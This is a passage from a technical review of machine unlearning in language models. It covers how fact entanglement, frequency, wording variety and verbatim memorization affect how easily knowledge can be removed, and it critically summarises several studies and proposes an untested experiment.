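where $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the question mentions entity $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of connections between $n$ and the nearest of a few central entities. A question that names several prominent characters scores high.

Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between +0.39 and +0.51. WHP, named after the "Who's Harry Potter" paper that introduced it, trains the model to continue text about the subject with generic alternatives. It weakened the correlation to between +0.16 and +0.33. The other method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's output on retained text. It made the correlation negative for every model and both subjects, at −0.14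 to −0.25, so better-connected questions were less likely to get a correct answer.

Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by shared weights. Well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent on each of those other facts damages the well-connected ones again. WHP leaves the stored connections in place and mostly changes what the model outputs. If that is right, the effect of entanglement on removal depends on the algorithm and on which facts are linked. Links within the forget set can help an algorithm that targets the stored facts, much as removing whole paragraphs scored better than removing scattered facts. Links to the retain set still spread the damage to facts that should be kept.

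The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the consistent signs suggest. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall, and the score describes the question rather than the fact. Shah and colleagues tested whether the link is causal by rewriting questions to name more or fewer entities. Naming more entities raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP and lowered it from 13% to 4% after ascent. But the extra names also serve as clues, which could explain the rise after WHP. Ascent on text full of those names may have made the model bad at continuing any text that contains them, which could explain the fall. The experiment shows that a question's wording affects what the model recalls after unlearning, but it doesn't establish that better-connected facts are stored differently.

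Someone can also infer the removed fact from linked facts outside the forget set, as in the Mount Fuji example. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports that measured unlearning effectiveness usually fell by at least 20% when the test accounted for such inferences.

### Difficulty as a property of circuits

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked for difficulty in the computation behind each answer. A circuit is the set of connections between a network's components that contribute most to a particular prediction. Cheng and colleagues first ran unlearning on TOFU several times to find examples that it consistently removed and examples that it consistently left behind. They extracted a typical circuit from each group, and then compared the circuit of every other example with the two. If $s_E$ is its similarity to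 the easy circuit and $s_H$ its similarity to the hard one, the difficulty score is

$$\mathrm{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. An example with $s_E = 0.8$ and $s_H = 0.4$ scores $0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 0.25$, which makes it fairly easy.

Cheng and colleagues used it to choose new forget sets and tried four unlearning methods on them. Compared with TOFU's usual forget set, average unlearning effectiveness was 3.3 points higher on the easy set and 14.1 points lower on the hard one. Easy examples relied on a few heavily reused connections in the early and middle layers, while hard ones used more varied connections, more of them close to the output. They interpret the pattern in the hard examples as knowledge that is stored redundantly and entangled with other knowledge.

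The redundancy part of this reading has better support than the entanglement part. Unlearning the hard set lowered accuracy on the retain set by only 2.4 points, so the main problem was that the targets survived. The study did not measure how far the hard circuits overlapped with those for kept facts. Its score correlates only weakly (−0.27) with an earlier difficulty measure based on how much small weight changes affect an example's probability. The score doesn't need an unlearning run for each new example, but finding the two reference circuits does require unlearning.

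Each question and answer in TOFU appears in only one wording, so differences in the number of paraphrases can't explain why some examples were so much harder to remove. If redundancy is the reason, a model can apparently form several routes to an answer from a single wording. Comparing circuits for the same fact learned from one wording and from many would show whether varied restatements add more routes, but Cheng and colleagues did not make this comparison.

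## Whether repetition or variety makes knowledge last

The hard examples that Cheng and colleagues found had only one wording each, so something besides rewording can make a fact hard to remove. It may be how often the model saw the fact, or whether it learned the fact in pretraining or in finetuning. In ordinary training data, facts that appear in more wordings also tend to be repeated more often and learned in pretraining. The web states a famous fact many times in many wordings, and models learn it during pretraining, whereas models learned about Reid Perry from a few sentences in a short finetuning run. Even within that run, Wu and colleagues trained the model three times as much on a fact with three wordings as on a fact with one.

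### How often a fact appears

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether facts that appear more often in training data are harder to remove. They first trained four small GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. The biographies were modelled on those of Allen-Zhu and Li. The training data also included questions about half of the people. One sixth of the people formed a high-count group, with ten times as many biographies each as everyone else. By the end of training, the models completed biographies almost perfectly. They also correctly answered about 80% of questions about people for whom they had seen no questions in training. Accuracy on these questions differed little between the high-count group and a low-count group of the same size.

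Krishnan and colleagues then removed one attribute, such as the employer, for everyone in one of these two groups. They used only questions and answers to remove it, but tested the models on biographies as well. They tried three methods, all with a retain term:

- **Gradient ascent**, which with this term is much like gradient difference.
- **Refusal training**, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know".
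- **SimNPO**, a variant of negative preference optimization (NPO).

NPO minimizes

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_w(a\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $p_w(a\mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a constant. This loss approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the updates get weaker, whereas the loss in plain gradient ascent has no limit. SimNPO leaves out the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

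After gradient ascent to remove employers from the smallest model, accuracy on questions fell below 20% for both groups, but the model still completed biographies about 20 percentage points more accurately for the high-count group. More knowledge about the high-count group also remained in larger models and after unlearning with SimNPO. Refusal training hardly removed anything, since accuracy on biographies stayed at 98% or more for both groups.

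The two groups had scored about the same before unlearning, so similar accuracy can hide differences in how well facts resist unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues created the extra biographies by drawing new sentence templates. High-count people therefore had more wordings as well as more exposures, and the experiment can't show which of the two made facts about them harder to unlearn. A third group, with ten exact copies of each biography, would have separated the two effects.

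For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often the subject and answer of a question occurred within 200 tokens of each other in that data, and divided the questions into three groups by this count. The table shows the median count in each group. According to Ai2, which develops OLMo, this kind of analysis is effectively impossible for most language models because nobody outside the developer knows what they were trained on.

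| Questions about | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 |
| Assorted facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 |

The researchers removed facts from either the low-frequency or the high-frequency group and used the medium-frequency group as retain data. Rare facts were consistently easier to remove. When removal had damaged the model's other abilities equally, the model still answered more reworded questions about frequent facts than about rare ones.

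These counts measure exposure only roughly. "China" and "Beijing" occur together about 28 million times, but many of those passages presumably don't say that Beijing is the capital of China. The counts also don't separate new wordings from copies of old ones. *LMEnt* (2025) counts mentions of entities instead of matching strings, and reports that models generally recall frequent facts better. But over intervals of 20,000 pretraining steps, models forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared at least 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that appeared one to ten times. So recall depends on more than frequency, possibly including when a fact appears in training and how texts refer to its subject.

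### When two tests disagree

Krishnan and colleagues scored the OLMo models in two ways. In one test, they asked a reworded question and compared the model's answer with the right one. In the other, they showed the model a question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. In some runs, the model stopped giving the right answers about frequent facts, but its score on the true-or-false test never fell below 99%, so it could apparently still recognize facts that it no longer produced.

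The right response to every item in the true-or-false test was "True", so a model that had merely come to favour "True" would also have scored well. But such a bias wouldn't easily explain why scores were lower for rare facts.

The measured side effects also depended on the test. Generated answers to unrelated questions got worse during unlearning, while scores on two multiple-choice tests, which depend on probabilities, held steady. A researcher could conclude from the generated answers alone that unlearning had removed the frequent facts but damaged the model, or from the probabilities alone that it had done neither.

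### Popular facts aren't always harder to remove

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, ranked 11,600 questions about real facts by how many people view the Wikipedia page of the subject. They finetuned each model on all the questions for five epochs, so every fact got the same amount of recent training, and then removed either the most popular or the least popular 10%. These are their results for gradient ascent, where a score of 1 means that the model's answers contain all the words of the correct ones:

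| Model | Facts removed | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Rare | 0.46 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
| Gemma 7B | Popular | 0.91 → 0.85 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rare | 0.97 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Popular | 1.00 → 0.19 | 0.99 → 0.41 |

Unlearning barely changed Gemma's recall of popular facts. In Llama, recall of popular facts fell much further than recall of rare ones under the same settings, and the model lost much more of its other knowledge. Borisiuk and colleagues count both results as signs that popular facts are harder to unlearn.

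The Llama result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because stronger removal usually does more damage whatever its target. A fair comparison has to consider the trade-off between retaining and forgetting. Putting the gradient ascent scores into the exponential model used earlier for Norm-AUC gives about 0.76 for rare facts and 0.65 for popular ones, which supports their view. But when they used gradient difference to remove 15% of the facts, the same calculation gives 0.71 for rare facts and 0.74 for popular ones. Each figure comes from one point on a curve and one random seed, so we can say only that the effect of popularity in Llama depends on the method.

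### Pretrained and finetuned knowledge

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared knowledge from pretraining with knowledge from finetuning in two models that take both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The pretrained knowledge covered real faces and landmarks, and the finetuned knowledge covered invented people and landmarks. They then ran NPO with the same settings on each set and measured how well the models could still answer questions about the images.

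Under NPO, performance on the invented people and landmarks collapsed within the first epoch of unlearning, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, the gap was in the same direction but smaller, partly because some methods removed little and others ruined the model. NPO may exaggerate the difference, since it was the least selective of the nine methods in the paper's main comparison, which tested the removal of real knowledge.

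Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If someone learned a fact by finetuning a model and kept the original weights, going back to those weights removes the fact at no cost to what the original model knew. For pretrained knowledge there is no such earlier model to go back to. Suppose that the score on the target fact must fall by $\gamma$, and that it can change by at most $K$ for each unit of distance the weights move. The weights then have to move a distance $d \ge \gamma/K$. Suppose also that moving them can improve other knowledge by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$, but also imposes a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$. The loss of other knowledge is then at least

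$$\frac{\mu d^2}{2} - \varepsilon_0 d \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$.

The argument assumes entanglement through the penalty, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Their result depends on pretrained knowledge being entangled in this way, and is not evidence that it is. The argument about finetuned knowledge also has a narrow scope. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the facts to keep and the facts to remove came from the same finetuning run, so restoring the original weights would have lost both.

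The slower decline in this experiment could come from more exposures, more variety, the stage of training, or all three. A pretrained model was probably trained on many pictures of the Eiffel Tower and many wordings of the facts about it, while the invented landmarks appeared only in a small finetuning set.

*The Dual Nature of Unlearning* labels 28,600 facts by popularity and compares unlearning in pretrained models with unlearning in finetuned ones. Finetuning a model on the facts before removing them made forgetting smoother and left 10–50% more of the other knowledge intact. This is hard to explain by exposure alone, because the extra training added exposures yet made selective removal easier. Finetuning may have given each fact a recent and uniform form that unlearning could then reverse. If so, the finetuning that Borisiuk and colleagues did first could have hidden part of the effect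 of popularity.

### Ten later facts

None of these experiments varies the wording of a fact while keeping the number of exposures fixed. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, the study mentioned earlier in which varied examples helped models use a fact and not just state it. But they then trained the model on other facts instead of making it unlearn the first one.

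O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B invented facts one at a time, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained it on each fact for 24 steps, with one example per step. In the repeated condition, the examples were the same statement in two fixed formats. In the varied condition, all 24 examples were different. Some reworded the fact, and others asked and answered a question about it, described a consequence, or contrasted it with what people normally believe. This is a broader kind of variety than in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.

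O'Neill and colleagues trained the model with LoRA, which learns a small addition to the weights while keeping the original weights fixed. They merged each addition into the model before teaching it the next fact.

After being taught twenty facts by repetition, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen. After being taught twenty facts with varied examples, it answered 46% correctly. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. The later facts in the varied runs were also taught with varied examples, so these results don't establish that varying a fact's own examples makes it last.

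So O'Neill and colleagues separated the two. They taught the model one original fact in either way, then taught it the same ten later facts in either way, and finally asked about the original. They repeated this for 24 original facts and three random seeds.

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| **Original fact repeated** | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| **Original fact varied** | 7.8% | 44.2% |

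Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 28.9 to 46.3. Using varied examples for the original fact changed that accuracy by −2.4 points, with an interval from −9.2 to 4.1. Varying the wording of the original fact therefore had no clear effect, and a benefit of more than about 4 points would be hard to reconcile with the data.

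The table shows final accuracy, not the share of starting accuracy that survived. Immediately after training, models could use a fact better if they had learned it from varied examples than from repeated ones. The facts taught with varied examples therefore probably started higher and ended no higher, so they lost at least as much. Dividing these scores by starting knowledge, as in Norm-AUC, might make varied examples look slightly worse for retention.

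### Why the later wording mattered

A model trained 24 times on one sentence may learn to answer almost any question with that sentence. In the run of twenty repeated facts, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. Of its 327 wrong answers in those cases, 225 contained something from a later fact.

Another possible reason is the size of the weight changes. Training on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than training on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. But Lee and colleagues found the reverse in the feed-forward weights, which moved further with paraphrases than with repeated originals. If smaller changes explain the result, any method that makes smaller updates might protect earlier facts equally well.

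O'Neill and colleagues also tried forcing successive updates into more separate directions. This reduced the overlap between updates by more than half, but accuracy on earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, too small a change to establish a benefit. Some of the forgetting was probably general damage to the model, since its average score on unrelated tasks had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3% after it was taught twenty facts with varied examples.

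The model may still have held the facts it could no longer give. In the 54 failed cases, O'Neill and colleagues measured the log probability of a standard statement of the fact. In at least half of these cases, the log probability kept at least 69% of the increase from the original training. That statement was probably identical or very close to the sentence the model had trained on. If so, the model's memory of the wording outlasted its ability to answer questions, which fits poorly with the idea that rote memories are the easiest to erase. But one sentence's probability is indirect evidence, and O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the answers.

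### Copies and paraphrases during pretraining

Chang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024, during pretraining. As described earlier, the gains from exact copies of a passage were larger than those from paraphrases but faded faster. To measure the fading, Chang and colleagues defined retainability, $R(t)$, as the share of the gain in log probability that remained $t$ steps after its last peak. It fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps:

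$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

A larger $a$ means faster forgetting. They estimated $a$ for a 7-billion-parameter model at three stages of pretraining, using three tests: a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a statement that combined several sentences.

| Test | Training text | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | Copies | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
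| | Paraphrases | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased sentence | Copies | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | Paraphrases | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Combined facts | Copies | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | Paraphrases | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Paraphrases slowed forgetting in seven of the nine comparisons. At the late stage, which most resembles a finished model, they made no difference to the forgetting of paraphrased sentences and sped up the forgetting of combined facts. The advantage of variety was small and inconsistent, which fits what O'Neill and colleagues found about the original fact.

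The surrounding training also mattered in both studies. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 128, models learned more from each exposure but tended to forget faster. They suggest that a model accumulates knowledge of a fact only if the fact reappears before the previous gain has faded. Frequency would then have an effect independent of wording, because a frequent fact is more likely to reappear in time.

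### Fading and deliberate removal

A fact that survives later training isn't necessarily hard to remove on purpose. In the linear model described earlier, training on an example with features $x_l$ changes the prediction for a fact with features $x_f$ in proportion to $x_l \cdot x_f$. If the later example has little in common with the fact, the prediction barely changes. Gradient ascent on the fact itself changes the prediction in proportion to $x_f \cdot x_f$, the largest overlap possible for features of that length. Unlearning therefore updates the model in the direction that weakens the fact most, whereas later training disturbs the fact only to the extent that other text happens to share its features.

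Variety could make a fact harder to forget by accident but easier to remove on purpose. If training on varied wordings gives the fact one shared representation, later training on unrelated text might rarely disturb it, but an unlearning algorithm aimed at that representation could weaken the fact in every wording at once.

Studies of later training also have no forget set to separate from a retain set. A model that loses an old fact may lose much else at the same time, as the model of O'Neill and colleagues did. These studies therefore show how durable knowledge is in general, while Norm-AUC and similar metrics measure how much faster the targets decay than everything else.

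### The missing experiment

To find out whether variety itself makes facts harder to remove, someone would have to teach facts with equal exposures but different numbers of wordings, and then unlearn them. The facts about the Perry family would do. Llama2-7B trained on them for five epochs, so the necessary conditions are:

| Wordings of each fact | Times trained on each wording | Total exposures |
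|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 5 |
| One | 15 | 15 |
| Three | 5 | 15 |

Wu and colleagues ran the conditions in the first and third rows. Adding the second would separate the effect of repetition (first row against second) from that of variety (second against third). If their results came from extra exposure, facts in the second and third rows should be equally hard to remove. If each wording creates its own route to a fact, facts in the third row should be harder to remove than those in the second. If the wordings merge into one route, facts in the third row should be easier to remove.

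The forget set and the retain set could each be taught in any of the three ways, which gives nine training sets and, with three random seeds for each, 27 finetuning runs. At the 6 to 12 hours per run that Wu and colleagues report, finetuning would take one to two weeks on two GPUs, and unlearning would take more time.

However, equal exposures would not produce equal knowledge. A model trained 15 times on one sentence may recite it perfectly and still do badly on unseen wordings. Dividing by the starting score helps only if a score of zero means the model knows nothing. It would therefore be worth running a second version that trains every model to the same score on unseen wordings, however many exposures that takes. Researchers should also record how far training moves the weights, since this could explain the result of O'Neill and colleagues. After unlearning, they could test for relearning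 to distinguish erased facts from facts the model still stores but cannot retrieve.

As of December 2026, no study appears to have run this experiment. *Believe It or Not* includes a test that varies the diversity of synthetic documents while keeping the training set the same size, but it does so to find out what implants a belief well. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes a way to generate invented facts for studying memorization and learning, and suggests that it could be useful for research on unlearning. The experiment by O'Neill and colleagues would need the smallest change, because it already matches the number of training steps and varies the wording of the original fact. They would only have to replace the ten later facts with an unlearning algorithm.

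## Removing passages memorized word for word

If varied restatements make a fact hard to remove, a passage memorized word for word might be easy to delete, because the model would store it separately from its other knowledge. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that gradient ascent removed memorized sentences from Llama2-7B much more selectively than it removed the facts in them. But that model had learned a few thousand short answers in a brief finetuning run. Songs, books and web pages memorized during pretraining are a harder test of this idea.

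### Recitation and content

Removing a passage can mean stopping the model from reciting it or erasing the information in it. Someone whose lyrics a model copies may only want the copying to stop, but someone whose address it reveals wants the information erased.

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can stop reciting a text without losing the facts in it. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. A model that has stopped reciting *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* should still know that Harry sleeps in the cupboard under the stairs, so they count wrong answers to questions about such facts as damage. In the MUSE tests, by contrast, a lower score on such questions about the forget set counts as more thorough forgetting, as *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) explains.

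In belief-revision terms, stopping recitation isn't contraction at all, because a model that avoids one wording may still assert all the others.

### How a model recites a passage

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024), an influential early study, suggested that recitation would be hard to isolate. The researchers started from checkpoints (copies saved partway through pretraining) of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They continued training a control model on the original data and a treatment model on the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, came from web pages newer than the original data. They also made a scrambled version of each passage by shuffling its tokens.

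After seeing a passage once, in batches of 128 texts (far smaller than in Pythia's pretraining), the largest model could recite only about 12 tokens of it. Models recited more after repeated exposure, and better models memorized more. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches than earlier ones, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model memorized more from 20 exposures than the smallest model did from 40. Scrambled passages were usually harder to memorize than the originals, which suggests that models don't store passages as arbitrary strings.

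Huang and colleagues then looked at which parts of a prompt each recited token depended on. Most models with about 7 billion parameters can finish the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book with "thank you very much". According to a Stanford AI Lab article about the study, "thank" depends on the name Dursley in the prompt, while "much" depends only on "thank" and "very". Any competent model could predict "much" at that point.

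The control model, which had never seen the inserted passages, correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the treatment model recited. For the other tokens, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the treatment model into the control model. These transplants could make the control model produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when that layer used the control model's own weights. So no single place stored a whole passage, and much of the computation for reciting it came from ordinary training. However, the transplants used only the 160-million-parameter model, and a few layers differed enough between the two models that they probably stored something specific to the passages.

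Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, measured how much of a passage is specific to it. They compared each model with a reference model that knew the same kind of text but had seen the passage less often or not at all. For token $x_t$, they calculated

$$\omega_t = \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

In their example, "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models predict "is", so $\omega_t$ is near zero for that word and large for the digits. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of tokens accounted for 30–89% of the total positive difference. This suggests that recitation is easier to isolate than Huang and colleagues thought. But in the phone number example, the tokens specific to the passage also carry its information, so a method that removed the recitation by removing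 those tokens would remove the fact too.

How much damage it does to remove a memorized passage also depends on how closely the passage resembles other text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on simple children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times. In a second dataset, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switch them off. Removing memorized stories harmed the model's general performance more than removing random strings did. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent is biased toward memorizing natural text using features the network already uses for other text.

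The idea that verbatim text is isolated seems more accurate for a phone number than for a page of a novel, because the number is more like a random string and the page is more like a repeated story.

### Passages that came back

Huang and colleagues also tested whether earlier methods had really removed memorized passages. They used 90 passages that GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, could recite for at least 50 tokens when given the preceding 50. After unlearning, they tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Some prompts started or stopped at a different point, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows how many tokens of the passage the model recited on average.

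| Removal method | Original prompt | Prompt moved | Word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Gradient difference on selected weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the first two methods, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%. One of the passages was a Shakespeare sonnet. After unlearning, the model no longer continued it correctly from the original prompt, but changing "thereby" to "thereThrough" made it produce the correct next line.

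The comparison exaggerates the recovery somewhat, because it uses the best of about 1,000 attempts with altered prompts but only one attempt with the original. Some of the moved prompts also include up to 20 tokens of the text that the model was supposed to forget. Even so, a model that had lost the passages should not reproduce most of them in full, so the methods had mostly broken the link between each original prompt and its continuation.

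Further training can also bring back recitation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o was given a summary of part of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*, it wrote a passage in its own words that fitted the summary. After finetuning, it reproduced substantial excerpts of the book from the same summary.

### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Some later work aims only to stop recitation. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, collected the 16,000 web passages that a model recited most closely, out of a million they tried, and had a larger model paraphrase each one. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase $y$ to the original $x$ by minimizing

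$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_w(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta\log\frac{p_w(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original. So the method removes a wording by promoting a restatement of it.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The book and web columns give the percentage of passages that the model continued with mostly the right words. The creative writing column gives the percentage of long word sequences in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in a large training corpus. Quotation recall is the ability to recite well-known books and poems on request.

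| Training | Books | Web | Creative writing | Quotation recall | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 33.4 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| Gradient ascent on the books | 0.4 | 28.2 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 63.9 | 61.0 |
| Finetuning on the paraphrases | 11.8 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 63.9 | 52.5 |
| ParaPO | 1.6 | 21.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 61.2 | 53.5 |

Gradient ascent used the books as its forget set and did slightly better on them, but it had much less effect elsewhere. ParaPO reduced recitation of books without training on any of the test passages. Training on pairs made from random web passages worked much less well, leaving the book score at 12.6. Memorized passages therefore seem to share something that training can act on, which is evidence that recitation is partly separable as a behaviour.

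Finetuning on the paraphrases alone had little effect. The model still recited books at three quarters of the original rate.

ParaPO lowered Llama's scores by about three points in general knowledge and four or five in mathematics, and removed almost all of its ability to quote on request. Qwen2.5-7B lost one point in general knowledge and gained three in mathematics, so the first two losses may not be inherent to the method. The loss of quotation follows more directly from the method, because a famous speech is also a memorized passage.

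Chen and colleagues got most of the quotations back by training another model, Tulu 3 8B, with an instruction that said either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". Its quotation score was 27.5 with "Copying: Yes" and 10.5 with "Copying: No", compared with 28.0 originally. The same weights produced both scores, so the model must still have stored the quotations when it wasn't reciting them. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that the method isn't designed to make a model forget the characters or events in a book.

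### Removing rarely used directions in the weights

A stronger argument for separability comes from changing the weights without a list of passages to forget. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in a given direction. A memorized passage is sensitive to small changes in certain directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so they have very low curvature when averaged over a large sample of text. The average stays high for directions that many texts rely on. Deleting the flattest directions from the weights should therefore remove recitation and spare general abilities.

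The calculation uses an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, let $v_j$ be the main directions in which its inputs vary, with strengths $\mu_j$, and let $u_i$ be the main directions of the gradients at its output, with strengths $\lambda_i$. The pair $(i,j)$ then has a curvature of about $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues rank all the pairs by this product, keep the top ones until the set $S$ holds 60% of the total, and rebuild the matrix from those:

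$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} (u_i^\top W v_j)\,u_i v_j^\top.$$

They edited feed-forward weights in three of the later layers of OLMo-2 7B. They then tested the model on passages from its pretraining data and on 512 historical quotations, all of which it had memorized. They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off, and with a simpler edit that ranks directions in $W$ by their singular values and ignores the data.

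| Edit | Passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet was trained on passages like those in the first column but not on quotations, and most quotations survived it. The other two edits removed both the passages and the quotations. Since the singular-value edit did about as well as the curvature edit, this result alone doesn't show that curvature is the right way to find memorization. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, leaving 28% of quotations against 40%. Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, so their method still needs some labels.

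The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had either memorized sums or calculated precisely using directions that are rarely needed. So the directions they deleted contained more than memorized text.

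The curvature edit nearly eliminated recitation but left logical reasoning almost intact. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Huang and colleagues, that recitation can't be reduced without making the whole model worse. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) similarly reports that training models on their own untargeted output reduced verbatim recall while improving their capabilities. But recitation is harder to separate from knowledge than from reasoning. The curvature edit also lowered the model's performance on factual questions by 14–26%.

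Recall fell most for rare facts. Recall of who runs a company fell by 78%, while recall of a country's largest city barely changed. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier model with different training data, but the result agrees with Krishnan and colleagues, who found rare facts easier to unlearn. A frequent fact appears in many contexts, so the weight directions that store it may be shared and therefore steep, while a rare fact may be stored much as a memorized sentence is. Varied restatement would produce this pattern if it moved facts out of the weights that hold verbatim text, but frequency alone could also produce it.

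Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the passages completely. Moving the prompt, as Huang and colleagues had done, raised the average length recited from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training might bring back more.

### Reserving neurons for memorization

Ghosal and colleagues tried to make memorized text removable from the start. They first confined updates from repeated stories to a reserved set of neurons and updates from all other stories to the remaining, general neurons. But the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories and came to depend on the reserved ones, so deleting the reserved neurons made the whole model worse. Wybitul and colleagues' selective gradient masking addresses this dependence by switching off the reserved part for some of the training.

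Memorization sinks are a looser arrangement, in which 70% of the feed-forward neurons in each layer are active for every text. The rest form a pool, and an identifier attached to each text determines which part of the pool is active for it. A repeated story therefore activates the same pool neurons each time. Other texts use those neurons less often, so they interfere less with what the neurons have stored. Memory of the exact story builds up there, and patterns common to many stories build up in the neurons that every text uses. After training, one switches off the whole pool.

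Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on one and two billion tokens of web text with some repeated stories. After ordinary training, the loss was far lower on repeated stories than on new ones. Switching off the pool closed at least half of that gap, and the models with the pool off predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did. They also predicted new stories better than models that had seen each story only once, so they kept the general benefit of repetition.

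However, up to half of the gap remained, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tried to extract the stories with adversarial prompts. The method also depends on recognizing repeats. It still worked when about 10% of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but much less well when 50% did.

This last requirement matters for varied restatements, because three documents that state one fact in different words get three identifiers and activate different parts of the pool. By Ghosal and colleagues' account, whatever the documents have in common should build up in the shared neurons, so switching off the pool would remove the three wordings and leave the fact. They measured loss on whole stories, which can't show whether this happens. They suggest assigning identifiers by topic instead, which might lead all restatements of a fact to activate the same part of the pool.

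### Copies that nobody listed

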